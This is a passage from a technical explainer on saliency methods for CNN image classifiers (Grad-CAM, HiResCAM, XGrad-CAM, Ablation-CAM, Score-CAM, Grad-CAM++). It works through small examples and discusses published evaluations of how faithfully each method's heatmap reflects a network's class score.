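$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

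which sums to 4. The top left raised the score by 6 and the bottom right lowered it by 2. The top right contributed nothing because its weight is zero, and the bottom left contributed nothing because its activation is zero.

The gradient at each position equals the weight there, so Grad-CAM's channel weight is (2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25. Its map is

$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

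Dividing the heatmap by its maximum gives the top right a third of full brightness, even though setting its activation to zero would leave the score at 4. The bottom right gets two thirds, even though setting its activation to zero would raise the score to 6.

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's whole feature map by a single weight. As Draelos and Carin point out, this preserves the relative sizes of the values and either keeps all their signs or flips them all. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so each channel counts for the class everywhere or against it everywhere. But a fully connected layer can learn that a smooth blue texture supports "airplane" at the top of the image and counts against it at the bottom, a difference that Grad-CAM can't show.

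Averaging can also hide evidence. If the other three weights in the example were all −1, the score would be 6 − 1 − 0 − 2 = 3 and the channel weight would be −0.25. Every value in Grad-CAM's map would then be zero or negative, so the ReLU would make the map blank, even though the top left contributed 6 to the score.

The values in the first Grad-CAM map add up to 1.5, not 4. That is the score of a different network, one in which all four weights equal 0.25. For any channel, the gap between the two totals is

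$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}A_{ij} - Z\,\bar{w}\,\bar{A} = Z\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, A),$$

where bars denote means over the $Z$ positions and the covariance measures how far large activations coincide with large weights. Here it is 0.625, and 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 is the missing amount. The covariance is probably positive for many channels when an image scores highly for a class, since activations in the right places are one way to get a high score. Grad-CAM then leaves out part of what made the score high.

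Errors need not cancel across the hundreds of channels in a real network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that in a simple network with random weights, Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight a half of each feature map that the single linear layer does not use.

### HiResCAM and its proof

HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping), the method that Draelos and Carin proposed, skips the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same position and then adds up the channels:

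$$H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g^k \odot A^k\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The rest of the procedure is the same as for Grad-CAM, including the single backward pass. The name is a little misleading, because the map has exactly as many cells as Grad-CAM's. What it preserves is the variation of the gradients from one cell to the next.

The proof for a head with one fully connected layer is short. The class score is

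$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b^c,$$

where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight from position $(i,j)$ of channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ is the bias. Differentiating with respect to one activation leaves only its weight, so $g^k_{ij} = w^{c,k}_{ij}$. Before the ReLU, the HiResCAM value at a position is therefore

$$\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

which is precisely the part of the sum that belongs to that position. The values over all positions add up to $y^c - b^c$. The bias is the same for every image, so leaving it out loses nothing about this particular image.

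In the worked example, HiResCAM gives 6, 0, 0 and −2, and after the ReLU only the top left remains.

Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression. In a model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the coefficients describe the model in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction. In the network, the convolutional layers supply the $x$ values and the fully connected layer is the regression. They also note that because the gradients are the layer's weights, software can compute the map during the forward pass and use it in training without an extra backward pass.

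The guarantee requires both the last convolutional layer and a head with only one fully connected layer, and it lapses when there are more.

Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM reduces to CAM on networks where CAM works. In those networks, every gradient in channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$, so multiplying gradients by activations position by position gives $M^c_{ij}/Z$, the same map as averaging the gradients first. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore generalise CAM in different ways. They give the same map on an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet but can give different maps when the weights vary by position.

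A comparison of the two methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the head. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turns malware files into images and classifies them, reports negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and uses only Grad-CAM for its measurements. This result supports Grad-CAM's averaging step only if the head has position-specific weights, because the maps have to agree when the head uses global average pooling. Computing both maps is still a useful check on a finished network, because any difference beyond rounding error means that averaging has discarded information.

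### A second justification, and a defence of averaging

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* derives the same products from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player's share is how much that player raises the payoff on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Here the players are the positions of the feature map, the payoff is the class score, and a player is absent when all channels at its position are set to zero.

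With one fully connected layer, the order in which regions are added doesn't change their effect on the score. In the worked example, adding the top left raises the score by 6 whether or not the bottom right is already there, and adding the bottom right always lowers it by 2. The Shapley values therefore equal the HiResCAM values before the ReLU. For other heads, the paper proves this only for a linear approximation of the score.

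The paper also gives a reason to average the gradients. Gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps keep the layout of the image, so a single weight per channel preserves more of that layout. This argument is reasonable for a deep head but weaker for a single layer, where the gradients are the learned weights themselves. If they vary erratically between neighbouring positions, that variation is part of how the network computes its score, and a smoother map hides it.

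Both derivations measure a contribution against an activation of zero. This is a natural baseline after a ReLU, where zero means that the filter detected nothing, but others are possible. Measured against an activation of 1 everywhere, the contributions in the worked example would be 4, 0, 0 and −1, which add up to the difference between the score of 4 and the uniform map's score of 1. HiResCAM's division is exact, but it measures the effect of removing activations altogether, not of replacing them with typical ones.

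### Distances on PASCAL VOC 2012

Draelos and Carin measured how much the averaging matters in trained networks. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs covering 20 object classes, and trained on 7,087 images labelled only with the classes present. They evaluated on 1,449 other images, which give 2,148 pairs of an image and a class that appears in it.

Draelos and Carin had to alter ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 for this comparison, since both normally end in global average pooling. They kept the convolutional layers, pretrained on ImageNet, and added a convolutional layer with 512 filters of 2 by 2, followed by one fully connected layer. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, this would give final feature maps of 6 by 6 and 18,432 weights per class. Many modern networks do end in one fully connected layer, as Draelos and Carin write, but most of those have global average pooling before it,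 so the tests apply to a narrower group, mainly networks with an adapted head.

For each class, they calculated the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the heatmap and the true contributions. The table shows eight of the 20 classes. Its last two columns come from a separate crowd study of the ResNet-34 variant and give the share of judgements in which participants found one map larger than the other.

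| Class | Grad-CAM's distance, ResNet-34 variant | Grad-CAM's distance, DenseNet-121 variant | Grad-CAM map larger | HiResCAM map larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3.03 | 2.80 | 63% | 14% |
| Bird | 2.69 | 2.76 | 57% | 29% |
| Dog | 2.57 | 1.47 | 71% | 14% |
| Cat | 2.34 | 2.24 | 52% | 23% |
| Person | 1.08 | 0.95 | 52% | 36% |
| Bicycle | 0.96 | 1.02 | 31% | 42% |
| Potted plant | 0.64 | 0.70 | 22% | 68% |
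| Sofa | 0.63 | 0.71 | 67% | 27% |

HiResCAM's distance is zero for every class in both networks. Grad-CAM's distance is never zero, and averages 1.31 over the 20 classes for the ResNet-34 variant and 1.19 for the DenseNet-121 variant. It is largest for airplane, bird, cat and dog in both networks.

An L2 distance depends on the scale of the maps, and Draelos and Carin do not specify whether they rescaled the maps before comparing them. A distance about five times as large for airplanes as for sofas therefore does not mean that Grad-CAM is five times as misleading for airplanes. In the worked example, the distance between the two maps is 5.8 for the raw maps and 0.75 after the ReLU and rescaling. If the published distances are for raw maps, a class with high scores will have large distances even when the proportional error is small. This could explain much of the pattern, since airplanes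 and cats are usually easy to classify, while sofas and potted plants are hard.

The crowd's judgements also fit this reading. Sofa and potted plant have the smallest distances for the ResNet-34 variant, but people saw clear size differences for both, in opposite directions.

### What people saw

For the crowd study, Draelos and Carin drew 250 image-class pairs at random and showed each pair's two heatmaps side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, chose which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. They could also answer that the two were alike. Five people answered each question for each pair, giving 3,750 judgements from 42 workers.

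Grad-CAM's highlight was judged bigger more often than HiResCAM's in 16 of the 20 classes, rounder in all 20 and more focused on the object in 18. Some differences were large and others small. For sofas, Grad-CAM was judged more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%, while for bicycles the figures were 40% and 38%. With 250 pairs spread over 20 classes, each class has only 12 or 13 images on average, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than the figure for any one class.

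The "focus" question measures localisation. Grad-CAM did better on it despite being the less faithful method here, and its averaging may explain why. A classifier may need only a small part of an object, such as a dog's face. If a channel responds to fur and its average weight is positive, Grad-CAM highlights fur wherever the channel is active, including places where the fully connected layer gives fur no weight. The highlight then covers more of the dog and looks more convincing. Draelos and Carin traced one photograph channel by channel and found that averaging had expanded the highlight in this way, by putting more emphasis on channels that happened to cover more of the object. One photograph only illustrates the effect, but the crowd's judgements of size are consistent with it.

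Potted plants are the clearest exception, with HiResCAM's highlight larger in 68% of judgements. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, Grad-CAM highlights only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlights other parts of the scene. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network had recognised the plant itself and would miss that the network also relied on the surroundings. Missing this reliance is a more serious error than a slightly oversized highlight, because finding such reliance is a main reason for making heatmaps.

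HiResCAM's less rounded maps may partly reflect how the networks were trained. The new layer would have about 369,000 weights for 20 classes (again assuming 6 by 6 maps), and Draelos and Carin trained it on only 7,087 images. Weights learned from so few examples could easily differ between neighbouring positions by chance. If they did, a ragged HiResCAM map would accurately show the effect of those poorly constrained weights.

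### What counts as a location the network used

HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition. Draelos and Carin define the locations used as the products of weights and activations, and HiResCAM displays those products, so the comparison subtracts a map from itself. They acknowledge that the zero follows from their proof, and argue that only a proof can establish faithfulness, because people can't draw by hand the regions a network used. Only Grad-CAM's distance is an experimental finding, and it shows that position-specific weights in trained networks vary enough for averaging to matter.

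The definition is sensible for a weighted sum, but it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "used". In the worked example, the bottom right position lowered the score by 2, so the network used it, but the ReLU removes it from the map. Contributions can also cancel within a position. If one channel adds 50 and another subtracts 50, the map shows nothing there, although removing either channel's activation would change the score by 50. A more accurate description of what the finished heatmap shows is "locations that raised the class score on balance".

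When softmax turns the scores into probabilities, only the differences between scores matter. Suppose someone adds 3 to the top-right weight of every class in the worked example. The activation there is 1, so every score rises by 3 and no probability changes. Predictions for other images don't change either, because the addition always shifts every class's score equally. But the contributions for the chosen class are now 6, 3, 0 and −2, and the map highlights the top right. The new map is still correct about the raw score, but it doesn't show what made the network prefer this class to another. CAM has the same limitation. The problem disappears if the network turns each score into a probability separately, as is common when an image can contain several classes.

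### From feature-map positions to pixels

Like CAM's guarantee, the proof does not cover the step from a heatmap cell to a patch of the photograph.

That step is a large one in the networks that Draelos and Carin tested. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of a receptive field as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{m=1}^{l-1}s_m,$$

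where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_m$ is the number of positions by which the window moves at each step in layer $m$. Each halving of the grid doubles the effect of every later filter. Applied to ResNet-34 with the added 2 by 2 filters, the formula gives 931 pixels, about four times the width of a 224-pixel image. Every cell can therefore depend on every pixel.

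Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found the same for the standard versions of both networks. The receptive field of a final cell covers 100% of the image on average in ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and 52.5% in VGG-16 after its last pooling step. The paper studied prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing cells of the feature map with stored examples of object parts. These networks display the matches by enlarging a coarse grid, as CAM does.

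Carmichael and colleagues criticise this enlargement because it does not depend on the network's structure. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the feature maps, a cell at the top right would hold information from the bottom left, but the enlarged heatmap would still colour the top right. Ordinary networks contain no such layer, so this criticism applies to the method's assumptions and not to typical heatmaps. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they started from an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in order of their brightness in a heatmap, until the match with the stored example was as strong as before. For VGG-16, this took 55.5% of the pixels with ordinary enlargement and 32.0% with a map that spread each cell's value over its whole receptive field.

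Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the dependence on photographs of birds. They drew a box around the most highlighted region and searched for small changes to the pixels outside it that would weaken the match inside. In one illustrated case, the match weakened by 75% although nothing in the box had changed. Because they searched for the worst case, the result shows that outside pixels can matter, but not how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

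Pixels near the edge of a cell's receptive field usually matter less than the size of the field suggests. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of pixels within a receptive field roughly follows a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full area. Pixels near the centre affect the cell through many more paths than pixels at the edge. A bright HiResCAM cell over a dog's face is therefore decent evidence that the face mattered, but this inference rests on a general tendency of convolutional networks, so it is less certain than the proof.

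Smaller receptive fields make the inference safer but reduce accuracy somewhat. When Carmichael and colleagues built their bird classifier on VGG-13, a shallower relative of VGG-16, and cut it off after the fourth pooling step, each cell covered 9.69% of the image on average. Accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 79.8% for VGG-16 up to its last pooling step.

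## Networks with several fully connected layers

HiResCAM's proof works because the gradients of a single fully connected layer are its weights, which are the same for every image. VGG-16 has three such layers with ReLUs between them, so its gradients depend on the image. HiResCAM still produces a map for VGG-16, but Draelos and Carin don't guarantee it. They knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for arbitrary networks, and they recommend a network with a simpler head for sensitive uses.

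The gradient of a deeper head describes how the class score changes only near the current input. For a head like VGG-16's, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write Grad-CAM's channel weight as a sum over routes. In VGG-16, a route from one pooled number to a class score passes through one hidden unit in each of two layers, so there are 4,096 × 4,096 routes, or about 16.8 million. Each route contributes the product of the three weights along it if both hidden units are active, and nothing otherwise. Removing the evidence at one position may switch many of these routes on or off, which would change the gradient.

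### Two heads small enough to check by hand

Suppose the whole head is the hidden unit from the earlier examples, with two activations as inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3), \qquad a = b = 2.$$

The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM's products are both 2. Removing either input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each product is twice the actual effect. The products add up to 4 instead of 1 because they leave out the bias of −3, which has no position in the image.

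With one fully connected layer, omitting the bias was harmless because it was the same for every image. Here the bias contributes −3 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. VGG-16's head has 8,192 hidden units, each with its own bias, and the set of biases that affect the class score changes from image to image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example of the opposite error:

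$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a), \qquad a = 2.$$

This score rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both produce a blank map, even though setting $a$ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, where the evidence is already strong enough that a small change in it doesn't affect the score. A map for a real network should rarely be completely blank, since some hidden units stay responsive, but it leaves out evidence that acts only through saturated units.

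Researchers describe such failures with axioms, which are properties they think any explanation should have. Three of them matter here.

- Sensitivity: if changing one feature from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output, that feature must get some credit. The blank map breaks this axiom.
- Dummy: a feature that the output does not depend on must get no credit. Grad-CAM breaks this one even with a single layer, as the top right of the earlier worked example showed.
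- Conservation, also called completeness or efficiency: the credits must add up to the score, or to its difference from the baseline score.

### Why a correct total is not enough

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), Fu, Hu and colleagues proved that at any layer of a ReLU network, the class score equals the sum of gradient times activation plus a term that comes from the biases. They also published a program that checks this equation numerically for any image and class.

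Without biases, the products alone add up to the score. Multiplying every number in the feature maps by a positive factor $t$ multiplies every hidden unit's input by $t$. ReLU and max pooling pass the factor on unchanged, so $y(tA) = t\,y(A)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} = y(A).$$

A correct total does not make the individual products right. If a third activation $c = 3$ replaces the constant 3 in the earlier head, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c)$ has no bias, and the products 2, 2 and −3 add up to the score of 1. But removing $a$ still lowers the score by only 1, although its product is 2. A map that assigned 1 to an empty patch of sky and 0 everywhere else would also have the correct total.

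For this head, no formula can produce a map whose values add up to the score and also match the effect of removing each position. Removing $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone changes the score by −1, −1 or +3 respectively, so their credits would have to be 1, 1 and −3. These add up to −1, but the score is 1.

### What max pooling does to the map

VGG-16's head starts with max pooling, so only the largest number in each 2 by 2 square of a channel can have a gradient. HiResCAM's products are therefore zero in at least three out of four positions in each channel. Adding up the 512 channels fills many of these gaps because the largest numbers fall in different places from channel to channel, but the map may still look speckled.

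The product is correctly zero at the positions max pooling discards, since removing any one of those numbers doesn't change the score. But the product at the maximum can be far too large. Suppose a square holds 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the gradient after pooling is 1. The product at the maximum is 5, but setting the 5 to zero makes 4 the new maximum, so the score falls by only 1. This may be common, because neighbouring numbers in a feature map are often similar. Grad-CAM is wrong in a different way. It multiplies all four numbers by the channel weight, so the 4 and the 1 add brightness to the heatmap even though they had no effect on the score.

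Computing HiResCAM just after the pooling avoids choosing among the four positions. Each cell of the 7 by 7 map contains the sum of the four products in its square. The cells are 32 pixels wide instead of 16. The ReLUs between the fully connected layers still cause the same errors.

### XGrad-CAM: a weighted average of the gradients

XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, changes only Grad-CAM's averaging step. Each gradient counts in proportion to the activation at its position:

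$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}.$$

For the worked example from the single-layer head,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the channel weight is (6 − 2)/6 = 2/3, and the map is

$$\frac{2}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.67 \\ 0 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

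The values add up to the score, 4, whereas Grad-CAM's added up to 1.5. But the bottom right is still bright, even though it lowered the score by 2. After division by the maximum, the picture is identical to Grad-CAM's, because with one channel any positive weight gives the same picture.

The new weights make a difference when there are several channels to balance, or when the plain average has the wrong sign. In the earlier example where the other three gradients were all −1 and Grad-CAM's map was blank, XGrad-CAM's weight would be 3/6 = 0.5, so its map would show the top left, along with two positions that lowered the score.

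Fu and colleagues derived the formula from conservation and a stricter version of sensitivity, under which a channel's total credit should equal the drop in score when that channel is removed. These two requirements can conflict, as they do in the small heads above, so the formula can only approximate them. On VGG-16, its total also differs from the score by the bias term. Like Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM needs only one backward pass, but it uses the same gradients, so a saturated head still gives a blank map.

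### Integrated gradients: following the score up from zero

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, apply this to the head of a network. With feature maps of zeros as the baseline, their map is

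$$I^c_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}\int_0^1 g^k_{ij}(tA)\,dt,$$

where $g^k_{ij}(tA)$ is the gradient when every number in the feature maps is scaled by $t$.

In the saturated head, $a$ rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 afterwards, so the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the score would fall if $a$ were removed. In the head $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$, the unit becomes active only in the last quarter of the path, so each input gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the two credits add up to the score. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the credits always add up to the difference between the score for the actual feature maps and the score for maps of zeros.

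Replacing the integral with the gradient at the end of the path gives HiResCAM. Hamilton and colleagues prove that this replacement gives Grad-CAM only if the gradients within each channel are the same at every position. They tested the integrated version on image search, where networks compare two photographs by cosine similarity. For bird photographs and a VGG11, the gap between the map's total and the correct total was 0.05, compared with 4.25 for Grad-CAM. Blurring the 30% of pixels that were brightest in the map lowered the similarity by 0.23, compared with 0.15 for Grad-CAM. These results support the method for nonlinear scores, but the tests used cosine similarity rather than a stack of fully connected layers.

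The computation on VGG-16 is modest, because the convolutional layers need to run only once. Based on the layer sizes, 50 steps, each a forward and backward pass through the head, take about 12 billion multiplications, fewer than one forward pass through the convolutions. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 steps in their version, which starts from the pixels.

A less obvious weakness is that integration only helps to the extent that the head has biases. In a head without them, scaling all the feature maps by $t$ switches no unit on or off, so the gradients are the same along the whole path and the integral simply returns HiResCAM's products. Take the saturated head again, but replace both constants with a second activation $c = 1$:

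$$y = c - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a), \qquad a = 2.$$

The score is the smaller of $a$ and $c$, which here is 1. Removing either input lowers the score to 0, yet both HiResCAM and the integrated version give all the credit to $c$ and none to $a$. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and note that a Shapley-style average over the orders in which the inputs are added would give each input half the credit. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

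The method also requires choosing a baseline, and feature maps at a tenth of their normal strength are unlike anything the head received in training. Part of the credit may therefore come from how the head behaves on inputs that never occur.

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, use a path through images instead. The path starts from a black image and brightens it in steps to the original photograph. With $t$ for the brightness, their map is

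$$M^c = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big[\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}(t)\Big]\big(A^k(t) - A^k(0)\big)\Big)\,dt.$$

The sum in square brackets is again a single weight for the whole channel, so the method has the same difficulty as Grad-CAM with positions that affect the score in opposite directions. The map is no longer blank, but the credits don't add up to the correct total. If $a$ in the saturated head rises in proportion to brightness, the formula gives it a credit of 0.25 instead of 1, because it multiplies each gradient by the activation reached so far rather than by the latest increase.

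The measured gains are small. Sattarzadeh and colleagues kept only the 15% of pixels with the highest values in each map and recorded how much confidence the network lost. On a VGG-16 trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, the average loss was 47.96% with the integrated map and 49.47% with Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, it was 34.49% with the integrated map and 35.80% with Grad-CAM. The gain on ResNet-50 is nearly as large, although a standard ResNet-50's head is linear and the head's gradients don't change with image brightness. Averaging over dimmed copies of the image may therefore explain more of the improvement than any correction of saturated gradients. With 20 steps, the method took 54.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

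### Ablation-CAM: removing one channel at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, do without gradients. They set one whole feature map to zero, run the head again and use the relative loss in score as the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{-k}}{y^c},$$

where $y^c_{-k}$ is the score without channel $k$. The rest is as in Grad-CAM. This measures a real change in the network's output, however many layers the head has, and it gives the saturated head a weight of 1.

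For VGG-16, the head has to run 512 times, once per channel. This takes about 63 billion multiplications, roughly as many as in four complete forward passes, if the software stores the feature maps instead of recomputing the convolutions each time.

Removing channels one at a time fails when two of them carry the same evidence. In the head $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ with $a = b = 1$, either input is enough for the full score. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so both weights are zero and the map is blank. The table compares the credits for the small heads, with each input treated as a separate channel. All of these heads have a score of 1.

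| Head and inputs | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients on the head | Loss from removing each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 3), a = b = 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a), a = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c − ReLU(c − a), a = 2, c = 1 | a: 0, c: 1 | a: 0, c: 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), a = b = 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Ablation-CAM also has one weight per channel. In the worked example, removing the only channel lowers the score from 4 to 0, so its weight is 1. The map is therefore the same as the feature map and includes the harmful position.

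Even in networks where CAM works, the formula favours strongly active channels. Removing channel $k$ in such a network lowers the score by $w^c_k$ times the channel's mean activation, so the channel weight is proportional to that product and not to $w^c_k$. Multiplying this weight by the feature map then counts the activation twice.

In tests, Ablation-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM is largest on networks with several fully connected layers. Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the 30% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap for each ImageNet photograph and measured the average loss in the class's activation. On VGG-16 the loss was 26.55% with Ablation-CAM and 32.34% with Grad-CAM, and on AlexNet it was 58.51% and 66.47%. On ResNet-50, where they kept 20% of the pixels, the losses were 19.96% and 21.41%. They had expected the two methods to be nearly equal on ResNet-50 because its head is simpler.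 This is decent evidence that gradients through a deep head are part of Grad-CAM's problem, although the three networks differ in other ways.

### Score-CAM: masking the image with each channel

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, measure changes in the score at the level of the image. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it, so that only the places where the channel is active stay visible. Then they run the whole network on the masked image. With $X$ for the image, $H^k$ for the mask and $X_b$ for a baseline image of zeros, the weights are

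$$s_k = y^c(X \odot H^k) - y^c(X_b), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

Score-CAM argues against using gradients partly with an example of what it calls false confidence. Of three channels for one photograph, the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the score least when used as a mask. The weight and the score increase are not quite comparable, because a mask leaves part of the image visible to all 512 channels. The resulting score therefore measures the effect of the visible region, not of the channel that supplied the mask.

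The softmax over channels makes every weight positive, so a channel whose mask lowers the score gets a small weight instead of a negative one. Since the feature maps contain no negative numbers either, no channel can count as evidence against the class, and the final ReLU has no effect. The softmax also cancels the baseline, because subtracting the same number from every $s_k$ leaves the weights unchanged.

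The map depends strongly on whether the softmax is applied to probabilities or raw scores. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability, but their algorithm uses raw scores. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the largest weight could be at most $e$, or about 2.7, times the smallest. The map would then be close to an unweighted sum of all the feature maps, whatever the class. With raw scores, a difference of 5 between two channels makes one weight about 148 times the other, so a few channels may determine the whole map.

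Score-CAM requires by far the most computation of these methods. On VGG-16, it takes 512 forward passes through the entire network, more than a hundred times the computation of running only the head 512 times. *IS-CAM* (2020) adds an integration step, which requires even more computation.

In a test of VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the half of the pixels that Score-CAM rated highest lowered the class score by 31.5% on average, much less than the 47.8% for Grad-CAM. However, the test favours Score-CAM because it multiplies the image by a heatmap and runs the network on the result, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights.

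### Recent work on multilayer heads

A head with several layers can still be easier to explain than VGG-16's if the pooling comes first. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, each with either one linear layer or three layers after the mean over positions. Such a head takes one number per channel, so it can also classify the channel values at a single position. Applying it at every position gives a map for each class. The paper finds that these maps can remain informative with the three-layer head, though they no longer average exactly to the class score.

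In these networks, as in CAM's networks, all the gradients within a channel are equal because the head receives only the channel's mean. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore agree, but this does not show that either is exact. The single-position trick does not work for VGG-16, because its first fully connected layer takes all 49 positions of every channel as input at once.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) instead rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two streams, each of which can only rise when its inputs rise. Its SplitCAM method multiplies gradients by activations position by position within the streams. For the saturated head, one such split is

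$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a) = (1 + a) - \max(1, a).$$

At $a = 2$ both streams have a gradient of 1, so each reflects the evidence missing from the original gradient. However, subtracting one gradient from the other gives zero again, so the result depends on how the method combines the streams. This choice is another convention that the network does not determine.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second branch with sigmoid outputs to the classifier and uses it for the heatmaps, while the original branch still makes the prediction. Someone examining an already trained VGG-16 would therefore get a heatmap from a part of the network that had no role in its prediction.

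## Grad-CAM++ and the use of positive gradients only

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one and sets negative gradients to zero. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) proposed it because Grad-CAM often highlighted only one of several dogs in a photograph, or only part of a snake's body. Both complaints are about localisation, but a network may well have recognised the class from one dog alone, and a faithful heatmap would then show only that dog.

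### Three feature maps of different sizes

The argument for the method starts from a toy network with three feature maps of 80 positions each. The activations and gradients are both 1 where a channel has detected its pattern and 0 elsewhere. The first channel is active at 15 positions, the second at 4 and the third at 2, so averaging the gradients gives the channel weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80.

The three patterns could be parts of one object, or several dogs seen from different angles. Grad-CAM shows the second pattern at about a quarter of the first's brightness and the third at about an eighth, only because they cover less of the image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted all three to be equally bright. In this example, dividing each channel's gradients by their sum instead of by 80 would achieve this, because every channel weight would then be 1.

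The complaint is fair for this network. If the score is a weighted sum, each active position contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to it, so a faithful map should be equally bright at all of them. HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM, both published later, give that map. But the example requires gradients that differ within a channel. In a network with global average pooling, the gradients are the same at every position in a channel, so Grad-CAM's channel weight doesn't depend on how many positions are active.

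The toy example also covers only dogs that activate different channels. Grad-CAM++ still gives each channel a single weight, so if two dogs activate the same channels, their relative brightness depends only on the activations, as in Grad-CAM.

### From third derivatives back to first ones

For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues give each position a weight $\beta^k_{ij}$ and define the channel weight as

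$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $Y^c$ is some smooth function of the network's output for the class. To find the position weights, they assume that CAM's equation holds with these channel weights. If $T_k$ is the sum of all activations in channel $k$, the assumption is

$$Y^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k\,T_k.$$

They then drop the ReLU and differentiate both sides with respect to one activation, treating the position weights as constants:

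$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b}\beta^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + T_k\,\beta^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\beta^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\,\beta^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3},$$

which they solve for the position weight:

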